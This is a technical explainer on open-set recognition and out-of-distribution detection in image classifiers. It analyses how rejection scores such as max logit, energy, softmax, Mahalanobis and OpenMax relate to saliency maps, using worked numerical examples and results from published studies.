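# What saliency maps can and cannot show about images rejected as unknown

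## Open-set recognition, rejection scores and saliency maps

Open-set recognition is the task of sorting images into the classes a system learned in training while rejecting images that belong to none of them. Suppose a system trained on photographs of cats, dogs and horses is shown a fox and returns "unknown". A classifier with no reject option would have to pick one of the three labels, probably "dog". If the system had labelled a photograph "dog", a user who asked why would commonly get a saliency map, an image-shaped display of how much each region contributed to that output. For the fox there is no matching output to display, because the network has no fox unit and "unknown" is not a visible property that an animal can have more or less of. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) points out that many of the best-performing rejection methods give no reason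 for rejecting a particular input.

### Known, unknown and ambiguous

A known class is one that the system learned to recognise from labelled training images, and an unknown class is any other. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) formally define a task in which test images may come from either kind of class. For each image, the system returns a probability for every known class and a score for whether the image belongs to any of them. A designer can add an "other" class and fill it with examples, but Bendale and Boult (2015) observe in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that no collection of examples covers everything that might turn up. Foxes, teapots and chest X-rays are all unknown classes for the cat, dog and horse classifier, though they have nothing else in common.

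Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a neighbouring field, aims to identify inputs unlike the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes semantic shift, where the class is new, as with the fox, from covariate shift, where the class is known but its appearance has changed, as with a pencil sketch of a dog. Open-set recognition deals with semantic shift and also requires correct labels for the known classes. Most OOD detection also targets semantic shift, but its researchers usually take their unknown images from a different dataset and sometimes train on sample outliers, a practice that open-set researchers discourage. Whether a system should reject the sketched dog depends on what the system is used for. Yang and colleagues expect an ordinary classifier to handle the sketch, but they accept that a medical system may do better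 to reject anything that departs from its training data.

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, tested methods from both fields on the benchmarks of both and found that a method that did well on one kind of benchmark tended to do well on the other. They also found that the usual large-scale OOD tests mix the two shifts, in class and in appearance. For example, if a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs, has to reject pictures from the scene collection Places, both the classes and the look of the images change. Someone explaining a rejection needs to know which change the detector responded to, and a good result on such a test does not show this.

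A classifier can also reject an image that isn't novel, such as a blurred photograph that could equally well show a cat or a dog. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls this ambiguity rejection, and uses the term novelty rejection when the input is too unlike the training examples. A rule built for ambiguity can fail badly on novelty. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) gives the example of a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes, here bicycles and airplanes. Its confidence grows with distance from the boundary, so it labels a strange object "airplane" with great confidence if the object lands far out on the airplane side.

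### The decision rule and the standard scores

A detector is a score $S(x)$ and a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{accept } x \text{ if } S(x) \ge \tau, \quad \text{otherwise reject } x.$$

Here, higher scores mean "more like the known classes", but some authors use the opposite convention. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), the score measures strangeness, and the detector rejects when the score reaches the threshold. A saliency map of such a score has its signs reversed, so it is worth checking the score's direction before interpreting the colours.

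The threshold is usually set using only known images. *Not All Layers Are Equal* (2026), for instance, sets it at the fifth percentile of their scores, which accepts 95% of known images and rejects the other 5%. A rejection alone therefore doesn't prove that an image belongs to an unknown class.

Several common scores start from the logits, the classifier's raw outputs $z_c$, one for each known class $c$. The softmax function turns these into probabilities that sum to one, and the maximum softmax probability is the largest of them:

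$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline. It also showed how misleading a single value can be, since a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. The max logit, $\max_c z_c$, skips the conversion to probabilities. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for classifiers with hundreds of classes, where softmax spreads the probability over similar classes and so gives familiar images a low score. It remains a baseline for new methods, including the one in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025). The energy score,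 $\log \sum_c e^{z_c}$, uses all the logits. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) defines energy as the negative of this quantity, so known images have low energy and a high score.

Some invented logits for the cat, dog and horse classifier show how far these scores can disagree.

| Image | Logits (cat, dog, horse) | Maximum softmax probability | Max logit | Energy score |
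|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a dog | 4, 9, 1 | 0.99 | 9 | 9.01 |
| Blurred cat or dog | 8, 8, 1 | 0.50 | 8 | 8.69 |
| Fox | 1, 4, −1 | 0.95 | 4 | 4.05 |

A max-logit detector with a threshold of 6 rejects the fox and accepts the blurred animal. A softmax detector with a threshold of 0.9 accepts the fox and rejects the blurred animal. Subtracting the same number from every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so they don't reflect how weakly the network responds to the fox overall. Liu and colleagues report a real pair of this kind from a classifier of small photographs of animals and vehicles (the CIFAR-10 dataset). The softmax scores were 1.0 for a known image and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, but the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

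The Mahalanobis score works on the network's internal features instead. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take the feature vector $f(x)$ from the layer before the logits, compute the mean $\mu_c$ of each known class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all of them, and score an image by its closeness to the nearest mean:

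$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \, -\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c).$$

The covariance matrix discounts differences along directions in which the training images vary a good deal anyway.

Bendale and Boult's OpenMax adds an output for "unknown". It stores the average logit vector of each known class and models how far the most extreme training images lie from that average. When a new image lies unusually far from the averages of its top-ranked classes, OpenMax lowers their logits and adds the amount removed to the "unknown" output. It rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is too low. For the fox, the "unknown" output is the sum of the amounts removed from the cat, dog and horse logits. The network has learned no features for this output, so it does not replace the missing fox output.

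### Measuring a detector

Researchers most often compare detectors by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen known image scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. A perfect detector reaches 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Computing the AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. The false-positive rate at 95% acceptance, or FPR95, is the share of unknown images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known images, so a lower value is better.

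FPR95 and AUROC can change by very different amounts. When Liu and colleagues replaced the softmax score with the energy score on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the average FPR95 fell from 51% to 33%, while the average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. Both metrics describe whole collections of images and don't show what drove the score of any one image. Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between a classifier's accuracy on known classes and its AUROC on unknown ones, which is a hint that rejection uses the same features as classification. That would fit the hypothesis that a network rejects an image because familiar features are missing from it.

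### How a saliency map is made

Most saliency methods analyse a trained network without changing it. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls such methods post-hoc. Each one needs a target, a single number $T(x)$ that the network computes from the image. For an image labelled "dog", the target is usually the dog logit.

The simplest map is the gradient. For each pixel $x_i$ it shows $\partial T/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the target changes as that pixel changes slightly. *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives the same definition. The gradient measures how sensitive the target is to a pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributes. If the dog's ears have already pushed some internal unit to its maximum, a small change to them has almost no effect, so the gradient there is close to zero even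 though the ears mattered. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value, $x_i \, \partial T/\partial x_i$. In a purely linear model these products add up to the output, apart from a constant. However, a pixel with the value zero always gets zero, so the method implicitly uses an all-zero image as the reference for measuring contributions.

Grad-CAM works at a coarser level, on the feature maps of a late convolutional layer. A feature map $A^k$ is a small grid that records where in the image the network found pattern $k$. The method averages the gradient of the target over each grid to get a weight, adds up the weighted grids, and sets every negative value to zero:

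$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial T}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big),$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid and ReLU is the function that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The grid is then stretched over the photograph. In the tumour classifier of *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) it measures 8 by 8 cells and the image 299 by 299 pixels, so each cell covers a patch some 37 pixels across. No finer detail in the overlay comes from the network. The ReLU step has a cost too. A region that lowered the dog logit looks exactly like a region that had no effect on it. That loss is tolerable when the question is what made the image look like a dog. It is a good deal less tolerable when the question is why a score came out low.

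Integrated gradients makes the reference explicit. The user picks a reference image $x'$, often a black one, and the method averages the gradient along the straight path from $x'$ to $x$:

$$\text{contribution}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial T\big(x' + a(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da.$$

The contributions add up to $T(x) - T(x')$. If the dog logit is 9 for the photograph and 0.5 for the black reference image, the map divides 8.5 among the pixels. Using a different reference changes both the total and the map.

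Relevance propagation takes the value of the target and passes it back through the network layer by layer. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, roughly in proportion to what each supplied. The rules vary in how they treat negative inputs, but they aim to keep the total constant down to the pixels. Occlusion doesn't require access to the network's internals. It covers a patch of the image with a grey square, runs the network again, records how far the target falls, and repeats this with the square in other positions. The result depends on the size and colour of the square, and a dog with a grey square on its face may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

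The user has to choose the target for each of these procedures. Given a photograph of a dog beside a horse, Grad-CAM can highlight either animal, depending on which logit the user supplies. The target does not have to be a class. *InFeR* (2025), a system for visual navigation, replaces the class logit in the Grad-CAM formula with a measure of how unusual the input is, and the rest of the calculation is unchanged. So it is easy to get a map for the fox, but the map has to match the user's question. A map of the dog logit would probably highlight the muzzle and ears, and would explain why the fox resembles a dog, which the user did not ask.

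### Three questions about a rejection

Someone who asks why the system rejected the fox may want to know which pixels changed the score. This question about the computation has a definite answer for a given score and reference. A saliency map is the natural way to show that answer, provided the map is faithful, meaning it shows what the model used.

They may instead want to know what is unfamiliar about the object. A useful answer would be that the animal has a dog's muzzle but a brush-like tail and a colouring that none of the known classes has. Giving that answer requires naming features and comparing them with those of cats, dogs and horses. A bright patch over the tail does neither, and it could equally mean that the tail was unlike the known classes or that it was the only part that resembled one.

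A saliency map cannot show whether a detector was right to reject an image as unknown. That depends on what the image really shows and on how well the detector's score separates known from unknown, and the map contains neither. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that scores taken from a classifier do not measure novelty itself. Logit-based scores measure uncertainty about which known label to assign, and feature-based scores measure distance from the training features. These often go along with novelty, but not always. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had never needed the features that tell dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. That detector will still reject some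 dogs, and a map can accurately show which pixels lowered their scores without showing how poorly the score separates dogs from the known classes.

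## Choosing what to explain when there is no unknown class

For a rejected image, the obvious target for a saliency map is the detector's score, because the system compared it with the threshold. A map of another output, such as the dog logit, explains the rejection only if the detector uses that output.

The max-logit and softmax detectors disagreed about both the fox and the blurred animal, so one map cannot explain both decisions. How well a score works also depends on the network. *Open Horizons* (2025) applied several scores to the same frozen networks. With features from ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, the energy score reached an AUROC of 0.65, the maximum softmax probability 0.60 and the Mahalanobis score 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. With features from CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, the Mahalanobis score reached 0.88 and the maximum softmax probability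 0.84. Shijo and colleagues compared only max logit, energy and maximum softmax probability, and the best of the three still varied by network.

### The threshold drops out

A detector rejects an image when the margin $S(x)-\tau$ is negative. The threshold $\tau$ is a constant, so it vanishes from the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial\,(S(x)-\tau)}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

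An accepted image of a dog and a rejected image of a fox therefore get the same kind of map, which shows the regions that raised or lowered the score. Raising the threshold until the detector rejected the dog would not change the dog's map. If the fox scores 4 and the threshold is 6, the map does not show the shortfall of 2, so an explanation should report the score and the threshold alongside the map.

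### Gradients of the logit-based scores

Let $t$ be the class with the largest logit and $p_c$ the softmax probability of class $c$. The max-logit score is simply $z_t$, so its gradient is that of the top class:

$$\nabla S_{\text{max}} = \nabla z_t.$$

The ordinary class map explains the label that the classifier would have given if it had not rejected the image. When two logits tie, as they did for the blurred cat or dog, a tiny change to the image can switch the map from one animal to the other.

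For the energy score, the derivative of $\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$ with respect to $z_c$ is $e^{z_c}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_c$. By the chain rule, the gradient is a weighted sum over all the known classes:

$$\nabla S_{\text{energy}} = \sum_c p_c \nabla z_c.$$

The maximum softmax probability is easiest to handle through its logarithm. Taking the logarithm does not change the order in which the detector ranks images, and it multiplies the gradient by a positive number, $1/p_t$, which disappears once the colours are rescaled. As Liu and colleagues show, the log of the maximum probability equals the max logit minus the energy score. Its gradient is the difference between the two gradients above:

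$$\nabla \log p_t = \nabla z_t - \sum_c p_c \nabla z_c = \sum_{c\neq t} p_c\,(\nabla z_t - \nabla z_c).$$

The last form shows that, in this map, a region counts in favour of acceptance if it supports the top class more than it supports the rivals.

Shijo and colleagues describe how the energy and softmax scores are related. Let $r = \log\big(1+\sum_{c\neq t} e^{z_c - z_t}\big)$, which grows as the rival logits approach the top one. The energy score is $z_t + r$, and the log of the softmax score (the maximum probability) is $-r$. Evidence for a rival class therefore raises the energy score and lowers the softmax score.

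### One fox, three maps

In another example, the photographed fox looks more like a cat than the earlier fox did, and the logits are 4 for dog, 3 for cat and 1 for horse. We assume that gradient times input divides each logit exactly among four regions. The weights for the energy map are the softmax probabilities, which are about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035.

| | Ears | Snout | Tail | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
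| Contribution to dog logit (4) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Contribution to cat logit (3) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Contribution to horse logit (1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Max-logit map** | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Energy map** | 1.22 | 1.56 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| **Log-probability map** | −0.22 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

For the ears, the value is $0.705\times 1.0 + 0.259\times 2.0 + 0.035 \times 0 \approx 1.22$ in the energy map and $1.0 - 1.22 = -0.22$ in the log-probability map.

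With a threshold of 6, the max-logit detector rejects this fox. Its map is the dog row of the table, where every number is positive. The user asked why the system rejected the image but sees only reasons to accept it, because the map does not show the features that a dog has and the fox lacks.

A softmax detector with a threshold of 0.9 also rejects the fox, whose maximum probability is 0.705, but for a different reason. The ears support "cat" twice as strongly as "dog", so they narrow the gap between the two classes and make the classifier less certain. If covering the ears removed only their contributions, the logits would become 3 for dog, 1 for cat and 1 for horse. The maximum probability would rise to 0.79, closer to acceptance, even though the max logit would fall from 4 to 3. A user who saw the log-probability map next to a max-logit rejection would therefore wrongly conclude that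 the ears contributed to the rejection, when they had actually raised the max logit.

The energy map's values add up to about 3.64, but the energy score is 4.35. The energy score is not a linear function of the logits, so multiplying its gradient by the input doesn't divide the score exactly among the regions. The map still shows how strongly each region affects the score for this image, but its values are not shares of 4.35.

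### The same effect in trained networks

The disagreement also appears in real classifiers. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated experiments on a method that maps the softmax probability instead of the logit. They used a network trained on 200 bird species and picked images for which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. The logit maps for the top two species differed mostly in intensity. The probability maps were almost complementary, with evidence for one species generally counting against the other.

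They then blurred everything outside the positive regions of a Grad-CAM map and measured the runner-up's share of the top two species' combined probability. This share averaged 0.288 on the original images. It rose to 0.461 when they kept the regions that supported the runner-up's logit, and to 0.759 when they kept the regions that supported its probability. They also altered pixels in the direction of each gradient. Following the logit gradient mainly raised the logit, while following the probability gradient raised the probability and the classifier's accuracy. Each map was therefore much more informative about its own target than about the other.

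In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) describe the extreme case of a region that raises every logit by the same amount. Such a region contributes nothing to the softmax probability, but its contribution on a logit map can be arbitrarily large. The fox's background comes close, with 0.50 on the max-logit map and 0.02 on the log-probability map. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer the probability as a target because the training loss depends on it. They make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM because the softmax gradient nearly vanishes when the network is almost certain.

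That advice suits someone explaining a label, who has some freedom to choose which quantity to map. For a rejection, the detector's score is already the quantity to explain, so the fading gradient is a practical difficulty to work around rather than a good reason to map something else.

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) raises a more serious objection to logit maps. Adding the same arbitrary function $g(x)$ to every logit changes each logit's gradient by $\nabla g$ but leaves the softmax probabilities and the training loss unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that a single logit's gradient may contain no information about how the classifier tells classes apart.

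The objection is much weaker for a max-logit or energy detector. Adding $g$ to the logits also adds $g$ to the score, so it changes the detector, and the map should change too. It is still awkward that, with these detectors, two classifiers with identical probabilities on every image can reject different images. This can happen because the training loss does not fix the overall level of the logits.

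Srinivas and Fleuret also suggest why logit maps usually look sensible anyway. One can treat a logit as an estimate, up to a constant, of how typical the image is of a class. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, so that these estimates matched the data better. The gradient maps improved, though accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. If they are right, a logit gradient reflects typicality more than it reflects how the network tells classes apart, and typicality is closer to what a rejection depends on.

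### Splitting a distance over features

The Mahalanobis score depends on the feature vector $f(x)$ and the nearest class mean, which we can call $\mu_t$ here. Its gradient with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla S_{\text{Maha}} = -2\,J^\top \Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_t),$$

where $J$ holds the derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. Lee and colleagues already compute this gradient inside their detector. Before scoring an image, they shift its pixels slightly in the direction that raises the score, which helps to separate known from unknown images. Their full detector also adds up weighted scores from several layers of the network. The target for a map of that detector is the weighted sum, and a map of the last layer's score would explain only one part of it.

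Within the feature vector, an exact division is possible. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, work with ordinary tables of data, but the algebra carries over. They start from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that pays each player its average contribution over all the possible teams it could join. Here the players are features, and a feature outside the team takes its mean value. The calculation normally grows exponentially with the number of features. For the squared Mahalanobis distance, Mayrhofer and Filzmoser prove that it reduces to

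$$\phi_k = (f_k-\mu_k)\sum_j \omega_{jk}\,(f_j-\mu_j),$$

where $\omega_{jk}$ is an entry of $\Sigma^{-1}$. The contributions $\phi_k$ add up to the squared distance. This measure runs opposite to the score, so a positive contribution counts towards rejection.

A contribution can also be negative. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and an image lies 2 above the mean on one and 1 above on the other. The squared distance is 5, of which the larger deviation contributes 6.67 and the smaller one −1.67. The smaller deviation is unusual by itself, but it is roughly what the correlation predicts when the other feature is high, so it makes the combination less unusual. Ranking features by how far each lies from its own mean would not show this.

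However, the division is over features, and a feature in a late layer usually summarises the whole image. A saliency method must then trace the features back through the network to image regions, which adds that method's approximations.

### Detectors with an "unknown" output

A saliency method could use OpenMax's "unknown" output as its target, but Bendale and Boult build that output entirely from the known logits. If $d_c$ is the fraction that OpenMax removes from the logit of class $c$, then

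$$z_{\text{unknown}} = \sum_c d_c\,z_c, \qquad \nabla z_{\text{unknown}} = \sum_c d_c\nabla z_c + \sum_c z_c\nabla d_c.$$

The term $\sum_c d_c\nabla z_c$ is a weighted sum of known-class maps. The term $\sum_c z_c\nabla d_c$ describes how the image's distance from the class averages affects the discounts.

Suppose OpenMax removes 40% of the fox's dog logit, 30% of its cat logit and nothing from its horse logit. The revised logits are 2.4 for dog, 2.1 for cat and 1 for horse, and "unknown" wins with 2.5. If these discounts stay fixed, the contributions to "unknown" are 1.00 for the ears, 0.95 for the snout, 0.20 for the tail and 0.35 for the background. The map of "unknown" is therefore brightest on the ears and snout, the parts that look most like a cat or a dog. Any information about what makes the image strange has to come from changes in the discounts, so treating them as constants discards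 it.

OpenMax's second test rejects an image if its highest probability is too low. Bendale and Boult keep this test because some unknown images produce a response that is close to a known class's average pattern but weaker. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) uses the same pair of tests to reject unfamiliar plankton. Anyone explaining a rejection has to establish which test caused it before choosing a target.

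A designer can instead train an additional output for "unknown". This output has its own learned logit, so any method for making class maps will work on it. But the network has to learn this output from stand-ins for unknowns. Zhou, Ye and Zhan (2021), in *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition*, blend the internal features of known images to make these stand-ins. *Few-shot Open-set Recognition Using Background as Unknowns* (2022) uses the backgrounds of the training photographs, and *Synthetic Unknown Class Learning for Learning Unknowns* (2021) trains a generator to produce artificial examples for several extra outputs.

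A map of an output trained on stand-ins for unknown images shows what separated the stand-ins from the known classes. If the stand-ins were backgrounds, a map for a fox in a field could highlight the grass. If they were blends of cats and dogs, it could highlight catlike ears on a doglike head. Even if these maps were faithful to the network, they would not show what makes a fox different from every known class.

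Some researchers also doubt that one output can represent all unknowns. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) argues that forcing unrelated objects into a single class distorts their natural groupings and lets that class overwhelm the known ones. It proposes as many stand-in unknown classes as there are known classes, each near the boundary of one of them. This would at least give a saliency map a more specific target, since "unknown, but close to dog" is more informative than "unknown". *LORD* (2023) also finds a single class of mixed unknowns hard to represent. One of its alternatives uses sample unknowns only as counterexamples while the network learns the boundaries of the known classes. A system trained that way has no reject output, so a saliency map has to explain the known-class scores instead.

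### When the map and the rejection use different quantities

The brain-tumour system in *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* combines saliency maps with a detector, and it is easy to assume that the maps explain the detector's decisions. They don't. The system sorts MRI scans into three tumour types and "no tumour". Grad-CAM uses the score of the predicted class as its target, while rejection depends on separate tests:

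- A colour check rejects an image if its red, green and blue values differ by 20 or more on average.
- A distance test rejects it if its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class mean exceeds 80.
- A confidence test rejects it if its maximum softmax probability is below 0.80.
- An entropy test rejects it if the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, exceeds 1.0.

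Only an image that passes all four gets a label and a Grad-CAM map. The published examples cover the four known classes and include no rejected scan. Giving a clinician no map for a rejected scan is probably better than giving a misleading one, but it leaves the rejection unexplained.

If a colour photograph fails the colour check, the tumour network plays no part in the decision, so a Grad-CAM map of its glioma score cannot explain the rejection. The colour check is an important part of the system. By itself, it gave the right answer for 97 of the 100 images in the paper's benchmark, which has 50 MRI scans and 50 other images.

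The distance test uses the network, but it can respond to features that barely affect the class scores. The network summarises each scan in 1,536 numbers. If its final layer is linear, the four class scores depend on at most four directions in that space. A scan could then move far enough in the remaining directions to fail the distance test without changing any class score or probability.

Experiments by Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, show that a Mahalanobis detector can work almost entirely with information that a class map leaves out. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10, with pictures of house numbers as the unknown images, and ranked its 512 feature directions by how much the training images vary along them. A classifier using only the top nine directions matched the full accuracy of 94.1%, while one using only the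 other 503 reached 20.5%. The 503 directions were better for rejection, giving the Mahalanobis score an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.881 for the top nine. A version of the score that ignored the classes and measured distance from one overall mean did as well as the original. These figures come from small photographs, and nobody has reported the equivalent test for the tumour network.

The confidence test is closer to the class scores, but a class map still doesn't explain the rejection. Suppose a scan gets a probability of 0.55 for glioma and 0.44 for meningioma. The system rejects it because the two are so close, but the Grad-CAM map for glioma shows only what supported glioma. As with the two bird species, the map for meningioma might look much the same. Even with the log-probability as the target, Grad-CAM's final step would set the negative regions to zero, removing the regions that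 lowered the confidence. The entropy test needs no separate explanation because any scan that fails it has already failed the confidence test. With four classes and natural logarithms, a scan with a maximum probability of at least 0.80 has an entropy of at most 0.72.

Other systems have a similar gap. In *Open Set Classification of GAN-based Image Manipulations via a ViT-based Hybrid Architecture*, Wang, Alamayreh and colleagues (2023) trained a network to recognise types of edits to face images and to mark the relevant area of the face. They tested three rejection rules, with average AUROCs of 0.89 for max logit, 0.82 for OpenMax and 0.81 for maximum softmax probability. The marked area comes from a separate branch of the network, so it is the same whichever rule rejects the image. In many cases it looked similar for known and unknown edits of the same general kind, such as two hairstyles.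 The marked area shows roughly the area the network focused on, but does not show why one hairstyle was rejected and the other accepted.

*NERO* (Chhetri, Korhonen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to explaining its own detector, which screens images from inside the digestive tract. The detector calculates how much each internal feature contributes to the classifier's outputs for an image, then compares this pattern with the average pattern for each known class. The maps show the four features that matter most to a known class. They are focused and bright on accepted images, and weaker and more diffuse on rejected ones. This fits the part of the score that measures departure from the known patterns. But the score also includes the contribution of the network's constant terms and the strength of the least important features, and the maps show neither. A diffuse map also isn't a reliable sign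 of rejection in general, because in the brain-tumour system weak and diffuse maps are normal for "no tumour", a known class.

*InFeR* avoids the mismatch by applying Grad-CAM to the rejection score itself. That score measures how far the network's internal summary of a camera image departs from a standard bell-shaped distribution. Higher scores mean less familiar images, so the regions that remain after Grad-CAM's final step are those that made the image look more unusual. The tumour system could do something similar if it recorded which test a scan had failed. The map should show the distance if the scan failed the distance test, and the log-probability, with its negative values kept, if it failed the confidence test. For a failed colour check, it would be enough to tell the user that the image is in colour.

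## When an image is rejected for what it lacks

The max-logit detector rejected the fox with a score of 4, but every value on its map was positive. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) would explain this. It proposes that max-logit detectors work mainly because images of unknown classes lack familiar features, not because the network detects new features in them. A familiar feature is one that the network learned in training and normally responds to a known class, such as a unit that responds to the shape of a dog's tail. If the hypothesis is right, the fox scores low because some of the dog features respond weakly or not at all. The fox's brush-like tail does not register as new, because the network never learned a feature for it.

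The arithmetic of a logit makes this plausible. The logit of class $k$ is

$$z_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{jk} f_j,$$

where $f_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, $w_{jk}$ is the weight that class $k$ gives it, and $b_k$ is a constant. An unfamiliar object tends to activate fewer of the features with positive weights, which lowers even the largest logit. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, Dietterich and Guyer counted the features with an activation above 1. Images of the known classes had about ten on average, and images of the other four classes about six.

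### Blurring the object

That count does not show whether the missing features describe the object or its background. To find out, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs that comes with an outline of each object. They kept only images with a single object, which left 15 usable classes. They picked eight at random as the known classes: aeroplane, bicycle, bird, boat, dining table, dog, potted plant and train. The other seven were the unknown classes: bottle, bus, car, cat, motorbike, sofa and television. PASCAL VOC had only 3,794 suitable images, so they added about 295,000 from the matching ImageNet classes.

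They then made a copy of each known image in which they heavily blurred the object and left the background sharp, and ran both versions through the network. Let $f_{ij}$ be the activation of feature $j$ on image $i$ and $\tilde f_{ij}$ its activation on the blurred copy. The on-object score is the average difference over the $N_k$ images of class $k$:

$$OO(j,k) = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i \in k} \big(f_{ij} - \tilde f_{ij}\big).$$

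A score above 0.02 marks a presence feature, which weakens when the object disappears, and a score below −0.02 marks an absence feature, which becomes more active. Dietterich and Guyer treat anything in between as neutral. A feature's effect on the logit also depends on the sign of its weight, so presence and absence features divide into four types.

| | Positive weight for the class | Negative weight for the class |
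|---|---|---|
| **Activation falls when the object is blurred** | Positive presence: blurring lowers the logit | Negative presence: blurring raises the logit |
| **Activation rises when the object is blurred** | Positive absence: blurring raises the logit | Negative absence: blurring lowers the logit |

For the class "dog", a positive presence feature might respond to a muzzle. A negative absence feature might activate when the image contains no fur, lowering the logit for "dog". Under the hypothesis, an unknown object should affect the network much as blurring does. Most of the fall in the max logit should come from positive presence and negative absence features, with little from the other two types.

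The blurring leaves the object's outline in place, so a feature that responds only to the outline may count as neutral. The test can therefore show that a feature depends on the object, but a neutral result doesn't rule this out.

### Contribution deficits

Feature $j$ contributes $c_{ijk} = w_{jk} f_{ij}$ to the logit of class $k$ on image $i$. Dietterich and Guyer compare this with the feature's average contribution $\bar c_{jk}$ on known images of that class. The difference is the contribution deficit:

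$$\delta_{ijk} = \bar c_{jk} - c_{ijk}.$$

A positive deficit means the feature adds less to the logit than it does for a typical member of the class. The constant $b_k$ cancels, so the deficits add up to the average logit of the class minus the logit of this image.

Image 838 had the lowest max logit of the unknown images. Its total deficit was 6.232 for positive presence features, 1.114 for negative absence features, 0.130 for negative presence features, and 0.050 for positive absence features. Positive presence features made up 83% of the total for the four types, as the hypothesis predicts.

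The pattern held over all 857 unknown images, so it was not limited to images chosen for their extreme scores. Positive presence features accounted for almost all the variation in the max logit from one image to the next. The unknown images with the highest max logits, which the detector is most likely to accept, activated these familiar features more strongly than a typical known image did, so the deficit in those features was negative.

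The four types depend on the signs of the weights. Training does not fully fix these signs, because adding the same amount to every class's weight for a feature leaves the softmax output unchanged. Dietterich and Guyer point out that their network started with small weights and that training kept pulling them towards zero. The weights of each feature therefore sum to almost zero across the classes, so a negative weight counts against a class relative to the others.

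### Three predictions

Dietterich and Guyer derived three predictions from the hypothesis. The first was that max logit would detect unknown classes better than the Mahalanobis score, because max logit uses only the features that matter to each class, whereas the Mahalanobis score weighs all features the same way for every class. Max logit did better on all five of their benchmarks. With known and unknown classes both from CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 0.757, against 0.540 for the Mahalanobis score. On the harder of two ImageNet tests, it was 0.732 against 0.515. In newer comparisons, described below, the Mahalanobis score often does better.

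They also predicted that hiding a known object would cause false rejections. On the PASCAL images, the AUROC was 0.671 (95% confidence interval 0.642 to 0.700). When they blurred the known objects and left the unknown ones sharp, it fell to 0.540 (0.509 to 0.571), so the detector could barely tell the two apart. This fits the hypothesis, but a detector that responds to new features might also reject a heavily blurred object. Even 0.671 is low, so the detailed results on deficits come from a detector that did not separate known from unknown images very well.

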